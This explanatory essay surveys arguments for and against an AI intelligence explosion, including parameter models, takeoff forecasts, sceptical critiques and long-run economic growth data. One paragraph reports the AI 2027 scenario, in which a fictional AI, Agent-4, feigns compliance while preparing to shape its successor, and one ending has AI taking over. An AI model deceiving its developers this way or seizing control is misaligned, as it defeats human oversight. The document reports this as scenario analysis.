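| Slow experiments | Laboratories complain that researchers are scarce, not that nature is slow. More researchers would find faster experiments. |
| Software too complex to improve | The AI could leave its software alone and move to faster hardware. |
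| Scarce hardware | If the first AI needs a supercomputer, there will be few copies and a slow start. Cheaper hardware will then remove the limit. |
| Bandwidth between AIs or inside one | AIs can divide up the research. Inside a brain-like AI, signals could get much faster, since neurons send only about one a millisecond. |
| The speed of light | Electronics could carry signals 1,000 times faster than neurons do before this mattered. |
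| A need for quantum computing | There is no evidence that human intelligence needs it. If it does, the explosion must wait for quantum computers. |

Several of the replies depend on AI thinking faster. The reply about experiments is therefore crucial, because the faster an AI thinks, the more of its time it spends waiting for results. Loosemore and Goertzel argue that it would be a strange coincidence if laboratories had run out of researchers and reached the top speed of experiments at the same moment. That is a good reason to expect some speed-up, but not a thousandfold one. Today's leading systems depend on large data centres, which is closer to the case where Loosemore and Goertzel expected a slow start.

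The 2012 version of Loosemore and Goertzel's essay includes a critical commentary by the futurist Peter Bishop. He doubts that an AI would understand its own design, since people can build neural networks without understanding why the networks make the judgements they do. But an AI may not need that understanding to improve itself, because developers improve such networks by trial and error and an AI could do the same. Bishop also complains that the essay never specifies how fast an explosion has to be. Loosemore and Goertzel would count even a century-long climb to 1,000 times human level, and many gradualists could accept a climb that slow.

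### From argument to parameters

Later work replaced these qualitative disputes with quantities that researchers can try to estimate. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers better algorithms on a fixed stock of chips. In its toy model, one AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers double efficiency, so that the same chips can run two AIs. If the number of papers needed triples with each doubling, the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the number rises by only half each time, they take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months, and the entire infinite series of doublings takes eight months.

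An intelligence explosion requires each doubling of software to take less than twice as much research as the last. Forethought expresses this condition using the returns to research, r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the power rule from the first section, p equals 2 − 1/r, so r = 1 gives exponential growth and anything higher gives an explosion. The four-year example assumes that difficulty never rises, which corresponds to an infinite r.

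Suppose the first doubling takes a month. If r is 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the one before. If r is 0.7, each takes 35% longer, yet software still improves about thirtyfold within a year. Forethought addresses the problem of scale by counting a new capability as a doubling if it raises the AI's output as much as doubling its efficiency would. It roughly estimates that r is between 0.5 and 2 with fixed hardware, so successive doublings could get either faster or slower.

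*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in 2025, presents the argument as a story. By spring 2027, a fictional American company called OpenBrain has an AI that codes better than its best engineers, and China has stolen a copy. OpenBrain uses its AI systems to build better ones until a small and shrinking group of people manages what amounts to a corporation of AIs. One of these systems, Agent-4, pretends to comply while it prepares to shape its successor, Agent-5. The story has two endings, one in which the AI takes over and another in which the developers slow down and keep control.

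The dates come from a calculation in AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*. For each milestone, the forecasters estimate how long human researchers alone would need to reach the next one, and then how much AI would speed up the work:

| Step | Years for humans alone (80% interval) | Speed-up from AI at the start | Forecast date of arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| From an AI that matches the best human AI researchers to one vastly better than them | 19 (2.3 to 380) | 25 times | November 2027 |
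| From there to an AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 times | April 2028 |

At a constant 25-fold speed-up, 19 years of work would take about nine months. The forecast is only four months because the speed-up rises towards 250-fold as the work proceeds.

The intervals matter more than the dates. A million years of human research would still take 4,000 years at 250 times the speed, so the forecasters' range includes futures in which the last step effectively never happens. A fast takeoff follows from the calculation's assumptions, but the most important of these are guesses. *AI Futures Model* (2025), a later model from the same team at the AI Futures Project, puts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the original did, largely because the team now expects less help from AI before that point.

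### The premises as questions

An intelligence explosion depends on the answers to four questions:

1. **Can AI do the research?** Writing code is only part of the work. Someone or something also has to choose what to try and judge the results.
2. **Do gains outrun difficulty?** In Forethought's terms, r has to start above 1 and stay there long enough for a large change.
3. **Do other inputs block the loop?** Computing power, experiments and training time could each slow an explosion or prevent one.
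4. **Is there room above human level?** Probably, since humans are the first species on Earth able to do science, and it would be odd if the first were also the best possible. Yudkowsky adds that most people cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. But neither point shows how much better an AI could get on a fixed stock of chips, and r must fall to zero as software approaches that limit.

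## The case for gradual change

People who expect gradual change reject different parts of the argument for an explosion. Some think AI research will get harder faster than AI gets better at doing it. Others think AI may well improve quickly, but that hospitals, courts and companies will take decades to make full use of it. Still others expect enormous change, but spread over years and across many organisations. Evidence against one of these views may not count against the others.

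### Allen's complexity brake

In 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves replied to Kurzweil in *MIT Technology Review*. They argued that faster computers would not be enough, because somebody also had to write software that could think, which would require a deep understanding of the mind. They expected that understanding to come slowly because of a "complexity brake": the more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to get any further. A chip contains billions of identical transistors, but evolution has shaped each structure in the brain separately, so neuroscientists cannot work out one part and assume that the rest is the same. The economist Arnold Kling, who quotes Allen and Greaves in his blog post *The Complexity Brake*, thinks that cancer research and macroeconomics face the same problem.

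AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* breaks Allen's argument into steps. Human-level software could come from understanding the brain, copying a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch, and Allen expected none of these by 2045. AI Impacts considers the argument under-supported, because knowing that progress is slow isn't enough to judge whether such software will arrive by a given date without a measure of how fast the field is moving and how far it has to go.

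Developers have since made a lot of progress by building AI from scratch. They train models on huge amounts of data and often cannot explain how the trained models work, so the complexity of the brain has slowed AI much less than Allen and Greaves expected. But AI research could slow in a similar way if models become so complicated that improving one part tends to damage another.

### Lambert's lossy self-improvement

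Nathan Lambert makes that argument from experience. He led post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful one, at the research institute that Allen founded. In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in his newsletter *Interconnects* in March 2026, he accepts that AI models are now central to building AI models. He argues that a fast takeoff also requires that the models be able to keep improving themselves, that each improvement lead to a bigger one, and that the loop not lose efficiency as it runs. He expects friction to undermine all three.

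Some of the friction arises because automated research is narrow. An AI agent can lower a single number, such as a model's error in predicting text. But a model with a lower error is not always more useful, and the best researchers improve many qualities at once. Lambert estimates that more than 90% of the challenge in good post-training lies in the last 1–3% of performance, especially if the model must not get worse at other tasks. He remembers similar excitement during his doctorate about AutoML, software that searches for better model designs automatically, but it never changed his job.

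Adding more agents also brings diminishing returns. A researcher who starts using three or four agents gets much more done, but few people can find good work for 30 or 40, and fewer still could think of 300 tasks a day. Copies of one model tend to have the same ideas. Lambert illustrates the limit with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If a tenth of a job cannot be divided up, ten agents finish it 5.3 times as fast as one, 100 agents finish it 9.2 times as fast, and no number of agents can finish it more than ten times as fast.

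Finally, people decide which experiments get computing power. Lambert regards this as a minor but permanent friction, and thinks companies are unlikely to let AI systems run experiments worth billions of dollars entirely on their own.

Thinking up tasks is difficult, but this limits progress only while people have to do it. Lambert expects AI systems to face the same difficulty when they take over, but that depends on how well they can choose research questions. Salvaggio (2026) questions this ability in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, because many recent gains came from training models on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and success at those tasks does not show that a model can tell when a line of research has failed.

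Lambert predicts that progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight. The first evidence since his essay suggests that progress is accelerating. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models had been improving on benchmarks at nearly twice their earlier rate since October 2025, and that AI itself probably caused most of the acceleration. But Lambert had expected 2026 to feel like a huge step, because researchers would be collecting the easy gains from a new tool. His forecast will be wrong if the pace keeps rising after those gains run out.

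### Thorstad's five objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad objects to a more ambitious claim than most laboratories make. He defines the singularity hypothesis as the claim that the general intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He is willing to grant that AI may approach human intelligence, and disputes only the growth after that. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold rise would take 20 years. Supporters often assume much faster growth. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in the first 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level before 18 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months.

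Thorstad begins with the principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. For example, someone who gives the hypothesis a 1% chance should move to 50% only on evidence that is 99 times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. The principle does not show whether AI research can provide such evidence, and the right starting probability depends on how much growth the hypothesis requires.

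He then argues that good ideas become harder to find because people find the easy ones first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs. By the 2000s it produced less than one. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years, the pace known as Moore's law, took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971.

But falling research productivity does not by itself rule out acceleration, because a better AI system, unlike a new drug, might help to develop the next one. Progress could then speed up if the capacity to do research grew faster than the difficulty. In Thorstad's chip example, transistor counts doubled 21 or 22 times over those 43 years, so each doubling needed only about 14% more research than the one before. If every doubling had also doubled the number of researchers, the next would have taken little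 more than half as long. However, chip factories would still have taken years to build, and other parts of AI research may get harder more steeply, as the writer Ramez Naam assumed in a calculation about the design of minds.

Thorstad's objection about bottlenecks applies Amdahl's law to algorithms, where the steps that engineers cannot speed up limit the overall speed-up. He thinks it implausible that people could make mining, factory building and power generation a thousand times faster overnight. This is a strong objection to an explosion lasting days, but a weaker one to an explosion lasting years. Even a constant tenfold speed-up, as in Ord's example, would be an upheaval.

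He also points to physical limits. The transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing in more of them makes chips overheat. Researchers would need to know how far away such limits are to tell whether they would stop AI from improving another thousandfold. Better algorithms could also raise performance without smaller transistors.

His last objection is that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but it would be odd to say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather forecasting, exponentially more computing has brought only linear gains. But whether those gains are linear depends on the scale used to measure them, such as Elo points.

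Thorstad invited his opponents to name a measure that does grow exponentially. METR's time horizon is one. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) reports that it has been doubling every three to four months since 2024. But it covers a limited range of tasks, mostly in software, and the computing power used to train models has also been growing exponentially. The time horizon therefore meets Thorstad's request but does not show that intelligence keeps pace with computing power.

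Overall, Thorstad shows that the philosophical arguments for the hypothesis are too thin. He notes, for instance, that Chalmers's comparison of Turing with an average person treats intelligence and the ability to design machines as the same thing, although many of Turing's more intelligent contemporaries could not have done Turing's work. But weak arguments for the hypothesis are not evidence that it is false, and most of the relevant measurements came later.

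### The reply in *Rebooting the Singularity*

In *Rebooting the Singularity*, the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson of Forethought answer critics such as Thorstad by distinguishing a strong singularity hypothesis from a weak one. They argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety, and that the arguments for it are much better and the objections much less convincing. Similarly, according to the abstract of the talk *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable, but self-improvement could credibly change what models can do within a short time, in ways that matter for safety.

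Thorstad's argument is compatible with a short burst of progress. He grants that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". His objections are strongest when the self-improvement loop must run through many cycles, because a small loss in each cycle compounds. A short burst would avoid most of that compounding, and could still produce an AI system that people did not know how to control.

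The weak hypothesis supports fewer conclusions, though. It gives no reason to expect machines as far above people as people are above mice. It is also harder to test, since almost any good year for AI could count as a period of rapid progress. A useful version would have to specify how much progress must occur and within what time.

Kirk-Giannini and Davidson also defend the strong hypothesis, with evidence about machine learning and with a mathematical model of when strong growth would occur. In the model's default setting, doubling the available computing power doubles the number of AI researchers. A critic objected, much as Lambert does, that identical copies would share the same blind spots. Kirk-Giannini replied that copies of an excellent engineer could retrain and specialise, whereas a company that kept hiring would have to settle for weaker people. His reply is persuasive for the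 first few copies but less so for the ten-thousandth, because the best lines of research would already have plenty of workers by then.

### AI as normal technology

Lambert and Thorstad concentrate on AI research, while Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for criticising AI hype, look at what happens to inventions after they are made. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Narayanan and Kapoor, counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant.

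Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, building applications from them, and getting people to adopt those applications, which all happen at different speeds. They argue that where mistakes have serious consequences, adoption lags decades behind technical ability because institutions and regulation limit the pace. An exam score is therefore a poor guide to economic impact. When a model passes a medical exam, it shows that a method works, but a hospital still needs a product that fits its records, staff who know when to distrust it, and a way to settle who is liable for errors. A review of their work in the online legal journal Jotwell describes their picture of progress as a "ladder of generality", which society climbs through slow human work that buying more chips cannot speed up.

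In slides on the essay, Narayanan says AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades". He predicts that in work, "everything will change yet mostly stay the same". He advises policymakers to make society more resilient and help AI spread. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) similarly object to writers who treat human-level AI as a magic solvent for human institutions.

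This position does not depend on AI models being disappointing. Many readers warmed to it after OpenAI's GPT-5 fell short of expectations in 2025, a reaction Narayanan and Kapoor call strange in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. By their logic, a model's performance neither confirms nor refutes their view. This makes the view robust but hard to test with the evidence that dominates the debate. The guide even describes the thesis as nearly tautological to those who hold it. The thesis makes a firmer prediction about adoption, and fast, deep change in medicine, law or government would count against it.

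The online essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that the effects may arrive gradually, at least at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. Slow adoption also need not slow the loop in which AI speeds up AI research, because AI companies can use a new model as soon as they have trained it, without waiting for hospitals or courts to adopt it. If that loop were strong enough, institutions that had taken years to get used to one generation of AI would suddenly face a much more powerful one. Slow adoption alone does not rule out an autonomous superintelligence, an idea that Narayanan and Kapoor reject.

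### Hanson and Christiano on continuous change

In a series of blog posts in 2008, Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether one AI project could get far ahead of all the others. Yudkowsky thought that a small team might find a few deep insights and build an AI that improved itself too fast for the rest of the world to match. Hanson expected AI to advance through many small innovations and a large body of accumulated knowledge, which no team could produce alone. He thought companies would buy, license and copy one another's improvements, so the leader would grow along with the rest of the economy.

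Hanson's example was the engineer Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory in the 1960s built computer tools partly to help itself build better tools. The team produced the first computer mouse and early hypertext, but it never got far ahead of the rest of the industry, which took up the ideas and developed them further. Hanson still expects the economy to double very quickly in the future, a forecast he bases on past changes in its growth rate, but he doubts that a single machine or company would take over in the process.

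Events since then partly support each account. General learning methods have beaten software built on hand-written facts, which favours Yudkowsky's emphasis on insight. But models acquire much of their ability from an enormous amount of human writing, which is close to the accumulated knowledge that Hanson had in mind. Lambert describes an emerging oligopoly of two or perhaps three companies with the best models. Neither a basement project nor a wide market of equals leads the field. Hanson's case for shared growth is weaker if the leading companies keep their most useful research methods to themselves.

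Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, stated the case for continuity more exactly in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff speeds*. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. The word "slow" is misleading, because doubling in four years means growth of 19% a year, while the world economy now grows at about 3% a year and takes more than 20 years to double.

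Christiano reasoned that before anyone builds an AI that can transform the world, somebody will build a slightly worse one. Because so many people want to profit from AI, they will put the worse one to work, and it will have changed the world a great deal by the time the better one appears. So a slow takeoff brings more upheaval than a sudden one in the years before AI reaches its most powerful form.

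Yudkowsky's counter-example to gradual change is the gap between chimpanzees and humans. Christiano replied that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, and for most of its history did not favour the abilities that technology needs. When it began to favour them, they improved quickly. AI developers aim at useful abilities from the start, so they are less likely to miss such large gains.

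That argument works best for abilities that developers measure and can sell. A company might use its best model only for its own research, or regulators might delay its release. Slow adoption could then prevent the earlier upheaval that Christiano predicts. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about institutions but wrong about the limits of AI, the economy might still be growing at an ordinary rate when AI far beyond human ability arrives.

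### Which scepticism remains defensible

By late 2026, some sceptical arguments had become less convincing. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, November 2025) argued that 60 years of experience contained no case of the process Good described. One of its charts shows spending on AI research rising while annual gains on a test called MMLU fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But MMLU scores cannot exceed 100%, so gains must shrink as models approach that limit, however fast the models are improving. El Louadi also saw no sign of AI accelerating its own progress, which METR's estimate for Anthropic now contradicts. His stricter claim, that no AI had sustained its own improvement without people, has held up better.

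Williams, who is sympathetic to scepticism, distinguishes "responsible" sceptics from those who deny what AI can do. Responsible sceptics accept that capabilities are rising fast and that machines could in principle do anything a human mind does. They can still doubt that AI will automate most AI research within a few years, that vastly superhuman systems will quickly follow, or that the world will change radically soon after that. Williams shares Thorstad's starting principle about extraordinary claims, but knows of no sceptical argument that settles the matter. He argues that the sceptical arguments show at most that enthusiasts are wrong about the speed and scale of change, not its direction, so governments still have reason to prepare.

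Past forecasts also give sceptics reason for humility. In 2022 a group of forecasters with excellent records gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano had said 8%, and Yudkowsky at least 16%. AI reached that score in July 2025. Everyone's figure was too low, and the people who expected the most abrupt progress were the least wrong. But success in a contest with checkable answers provides much less evidence about how fast companies and governments change, so doubts about adoption have held up better over the past two years than doubts about ability.

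For the next few years, the different views imply roughly the following:

| View | AI research and capabilities | The wider world |
|---|---|---|
| Allen and Greaves | No human-level AI before 2045 | No singularity before 2045 |
| Lambert | Large gains, then growing friction; no fast takeoff | Disruptive change, especially in engineering and research jobs |
| Thorstad | No dated forecast; fast growth is possible but will not last | No machines orders of magnitude beyond people taking control of history |
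| Weak singularity hypothesis | A short burst of rapid progress once AI can contribute enough to AI research | New dangers, perhaps before society can respond |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Methods may improve quickly | Slow adoption where errors are costly; most effects take decades |
| Hanson | Many small advances that spread between companies | No single project pulls far ahead of the rest |
| Christiano | Steadily more useful AI, without a sudden jump | Economic growth rises well above today's rate before AI reaches its most powerful form |

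## Does long-run history show acceleration towards a singularity?

The first assumption of the optimistic case is that change has been accelerating for a very long time. For human history, researchers can check this against estimates of population and economic output, both of which grew faster and faster for most of the past 10,000 years. Researchers disagree about whether growth followed one hyperbolic curve or came in a few large jumps, and about whether the process behind the acceleration continues today.

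### The doomsday equation

In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois calculated that the world's population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. They evidently chose the day as a joke, but their curve fitted the population data well.

In most animal populations, crowding slows growth because the animals compete for food. Von Foerster's team supposed that people are different because they communicate, so that a larger population can cooperate better against nature. They therefore let the growth rate rise with the number of people, N:

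rate of change of N = a × N^(1 + 1/k)

They fitted this rule to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. The best value of k was 0.99, which makes the exponent almost exactly 2, as in the hyperbola of the first section. Solving for N gives:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The typical gap between this curve and the estimates was about 7%. The table compares the formula with later population estimates, in billions. The estimates up to 1990 come from *Population Growth and Technological Change* by the economist Kremer (1993), and the others are rounded United Nations figures.

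| Year | Formula | Actual | Yearly growth the formula requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.7% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 2.1% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.7% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.7% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 5.9% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 | 14% |

For decades the forecast seemed too cautious. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in *Science*, and *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, by the mathematician Willms, found that population was still ahead in 1994. But the growth rate had peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, according to *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020). Population stayed above the curve for another quarter of a century only because it was already ahead, so anyone who checked the forecast against population totals alone would have missed the change.

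Population growth slowed mainly because people had fewer children as they became richer, not because food ran out. The physics blog post *End of the world in 2026?* instead attributes the model's failure to its lack of a limit on resources. Von Foerster's team had called for families of just over two children, though they thought society would need some control mechanism to get there. The past data did little to determine when the model's population would become infinite. According to the same post, a date of about 2100, with a slightly different exponent, also fits reasonably well.

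Even with unlimited food, population could not have followed the last stretch of the curve. Ord shows that a feedback loop made of separate steps can reach infinity only if the time per step shrinks towards zero. Population growth cannot meet this condition because children take years to grow up.

### Kremer's explanation

Von Foerster's team offered a formula and a loose story about cooperation. Kremer built an economic model that leads to nearly the same curve, starting from the fact that an idea costs the same to invent however many people use it. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, twice as many people produce twice as many inventions:

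growth rate of technology = g × population

Here g is the average person's research productivity. Kremer then borrows an assumption from Thomas Malthus: for most of history, better technology led to more people and not to richer ones. Population therefore grew in proportion to technology, which gives:

growth rate of population = constant × population

Kremer tested whether larger populations grow faster, using 37 periods from one million BC to 1990. In the simplest regression, each extra billion people was associated with annual population growth about half a percentage point higher. Growth was below 0.001% a year before 10,000 BC, about 0.04% from then to AD 1, and about 0.07% from AD 1 to 1600. It reached 2% in the 1960s. The relationship is weaker in samples that end around the fall of Rome or the Black Death, but it returns when later periods are included.

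A rising curve could have many causes, so Kremer also compared places that had similar technology at the start but different populations. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut the Americas, Australia and Tasmania off from the Old World and from each other. The larger regions had room for more people, so they should have advanced faster. By 1500 the Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, which is also their order by size. The Tasmanians lacked the boomerang and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The inhabitants of Flinders Island, which is nearby and even smaller, had died out thousands of years earlier.

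Four regions would fall in that order by chance one time in 24. The ordering is better evidence than another curve fit, but the regions also differed in climate and in the plants and animals people could domesticate. Kremer's calibrated model predicts 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas in 1500, about a sixth of the estimate he uses.

Kremer's model also explains why population growth had to stop accelerating. In a fuller version, technology eventually improves faster than population can grow, so incomes rise. Once incomes are high enough, people choose smaller families and population growth falls, so the model does not predict an infinite population.

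### A smooth curve or a few jumps

Output is arguably a better measure of the capacity to innovate than population, and its growth slowed less. The online post *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long the world economy took to double, starting from the time of Christ: roughly 1,000 years, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. On a curve like von Foerster's, each doubling would take about half as long as the last. But the doubling that ended in 1995 took 20 years, and the next took longer. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* concludes that the long record supports the possibility of radically faster growth, but that growth over the past half-century has fallen far behind the trend.

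Hanson's account of history allows for such a pause. In *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (1998), Hanson describes world output as growing at a steady percentage rate for a long time, then switching to a much faster one. The three modes are hunting, farming and industry. Each multiplied output by a few hundred and grew about a hundred times as fast as the mode before. In a later essay, *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, Hanson estimated that output had doubled about every 15 years over the previous century, 60 times as fast as under farming, which implies a doubling time of about 900 years under farming.

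The pattern suggests another jump in the growth rate is due. World output in 2019 was about a hundred times its level in 1820, so the industrial mode may be approaching the few-hundredfold growth after which earlier modes were replaced. Hanson wrote that this "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, with a doubling time of days. His blog post *Testing My Growth Model* gives a looser, testable version in which, within a century or so, the economy would shift in less than five years to doubling at least every month.

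This evidence is weak because three growth modes provide only two transitions to generalise from. Hanson's model also doesn't require AI, or any other particular technology, to cause the next transition. The model is useful here mainly for showing that a century of steady growth doesn't rule out a later jump, though it can't show that one is coming.

### Roodman's random history

Roodman fitted an equation with random shocks, to allow for events such as plagues, wars and lucky inventions, to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. He then used it to simulate thousands of alternative histories. Growth exploded before 3000 BC in some simulations, and the median date of the explosion, starting from 10,000 BC, was 1527.

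Starting from the actual output of 2019, David Roodman's model gives a median date of 2047 for output to become infinite, with a 95% confidence range of 16 years either side. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* expresses the forecast as a growth rate, with a 50% chance that the world economy will be growing by at least 30% a year by 2043. The model makes an eventual explosion in growth almost certain, but only on the assumption that its equation has the right form.

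He tested the equation against data withheld from the fit. For example, he fitted it to data up to 1700 and simulated growth to 1820. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though he had refitted the model to include the growth before each date. The industrial revolution was therefore a sharper break than the smooth model predicts, which favours Hanson's jumps. The four data points since 1990 were all low in the simulated range, because recent growth has been slower and steadier than the earlier record implied.

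Roodman also asked why output should accelerate at all. In a simple example, an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation, people reinvest enough to double all four. Doubling the first three doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. With four times as much to reinvest, the next generation triples each input, from 2 to 6, and output grows ninefold, to 36.

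The acceleration comes from reinvesting in technology. Standard growth models avoid it by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate whatever the economy does. Roodman finds that assumption implausible because richer societies spend more on research. But when he added natural resources that growth uses up, his simulated economy took off and then collapsed. He interprets the model's predictions of infinite output as a sign that the economy is unstable and could collapse as well as grow explosively.

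### How good the early numbers are

The agreement among Kremer, Hanson and Roodman is weaker evidence than it seems, because their early data overlap. Most people lived near subsistence until about 1800, so estimates of ancient output are largely estimates of population multiplied by a small income per person. Roodman's first figure, for example, is 4 million people at $400 each.

Some of the population figures rest on Roman and Chinese censuses, but those for earlier periods depend on archaeology and informed guesswork. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who compiled the most widely used set, wrote that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." The economist Brad DeLong points out in his notes on the data, copied online as *20 Century*, that the published estimates are mostly close together, which does not make them correct. One estimate for about 5000 BC is eight times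 as high as the others.

Kremer replies that random errors would tend to hide the relationship he found, not create it. That supports the broad conclusion that growth was far slower in the Stone Age than in the 20th century, but it supports the exact shape of the curve less well. If the estimate for AD 1 is too low by half, growth was faster before that date and slower afterwards than it looks. One modeller in the discussion *Does economic history point toward a singularity* doubts that "fancy math" on such bad data offers more insight than an ordinary verbal debate.

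### Kurzweil's milestones

Kurzweil's evidence for acceleration goes back much further, to the early universe. One of his best-known charts combines 15 lists of major events, from sources such as the astronomer Carl Sagan and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. It plots how long ago each event happened against the time until the next one. The points fall close to a straight line towards the present when both axes are on logarithmic scales.

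The lists' compilers knew far more about the past few centuries than about the Stone Age, and could divide recent history into finer pieces. One list might count the computer and the internet separately but treat all early toolmaking as one event. The 15 lists are also not independent measurements, because their compilers drew on much the same textbooks.

The way the chart is plotted makes the problem worse. Suppose that, because people remember less of the distant past, someone lists events from 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago. The gaps between the events are 9,000, 900 and 90 years, which form an exactly straight line on Kurzweil's axes. A scholar who made such a list in 1500 would have drawn the same line, with the events converging on 1500. To avoid this, researchers would have to set a rule for what counts as a milestone before looking for examples, and apply it equally to every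 period.

Theodore Modis, who had gathered many such lists for his own work, accepts that the milestones have come faster. But he fits them with a logistic curve, the S-curve from the first section, and puts its midpoint near the end of the 20th century. If he is right, milestones should soon become rarer. Both curves fit the past because an S-curve starts out almost exponential, so the chart is little help in predicting the future. Modis's fit also depends on the same subjective choice of events, so it is no better as evidence that change will slow.

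### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2017) asked what economic statistics would show if a takeoff were approaching. In his model, whether growth keeps accelerating depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily computers and software can replace labour and other inputs. If it is above 1, firms spend a growing share of their money on the improving machines. Eventually machines make most of the output, including more machines, and growth keeps accelerating. If it is below 1, labour remains the bottleneck and better computers matter less and less.

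In one simulation, the number of workers stays constant, capital becomes 10% more productive each year, and the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 1.25. Growth looks ordinary for decades, then exceeds the chart's range after about 70 years. Wages also rise steeply, although almost all income goes to the owners of capital.

Nordhaus first checked whether American consumers were moving their spending towards the goods that technology was making cheaper. Across 89 categories since 1929, the goods with the fastest price falls tended to take a slightly smaller share of spending, which slowed overall growth by about 0.1% a year. He then ran six tests on production. The later tracker from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* keeps three of them and adds others:

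| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's result for the United States | Stanford Digital Economy Lab, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between labour and capital above 1 | Ambiguous: close to 1 | Dropped as too hard to measure |
| Faster productivity growth | Negative: growth peaked in the 1950s | Neutral |
| Rising share of income going to capital | Positive: up about half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Strong evidence |
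| Capital rising ever faster relative to output | Negative: the ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 | Dropped: a takeoff could eventually lower the ratio |
| Information technology a rising share of capital | Positive, mostly from software and other intellectual property | Mild to strong evidence, depending on the measure |
| Rapid productivity growth hidden by poor measurement | Negative: no broad acceleration outside the technology industries | Dropped for lack of regular data |

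Nordhaus extended the two positive trends to see when growth might pass 20% a year. Capital's share of income would reach the necessary level around 2100, give or take 20 years, and information technology's share of capital would take more than a century. He concluded that the singularity was not near. But straight-line extrapolation is a poor way to date a process that would speed up, as his own simulation shows.

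The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's tracker now has 12 indicators. On 1 July 2026 the lab rated six as neutral, four as mild evidence and two as strong evidence, and saw "no decisive evidence of transformation". Real interest rates, which should rise if investors expect much faster growth, had moved from neutral in the tracker's previous version to mild. The two strong ratings went to capital's share of income and to the share of software and research in the capital stock, but both continued an old upward trend and show no recent break. The lab compares recent data with the level of each trend in 2010, so an indicator that rises steadily can get a high rating without accelerating.

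These results are good evidence that no economic takeoff had happened by mid-2026. They are weaker evidence about the next few years, because a feedback loop inside AI companies could run for some time before it changed national productivity figures. The blog post *Failed Singularity Model* also notes that growth accelerates in Nordhaus's simulation even though the rate of innovation is constant, so his tests are about machines replacing workers rather than AI speeding up research.

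The elasticity could change as well. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) presents a model in which labour and capital complement each other at any given moment, so the economy would fail Nordhaus's first test. But as firms accumulate data, machines become productive enough to replace people task by task, and output still goes to infinity. An elasticity measured before most work can be automated may therefore be a poor guide to its value afterwards.

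### From more people to more machines

The long acceleration of growth depended on extra output leading to more people, and therefore more inventors. In richer countries, extra output no longer has this effect. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that this explains why output accelerated over 10,000 years while income per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for the past 150 years.

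If AI systems can do the work of inventors, greater output would again produce more inventors, and much faster than it did through population growth. A company could spend its revenue on chips, run more AI researchers on them, and use their discoveries to earn more revenue. Kremer's evidence would then be relevant to AI, because it suggests that such a loop accelerated growth when the inventors were human.

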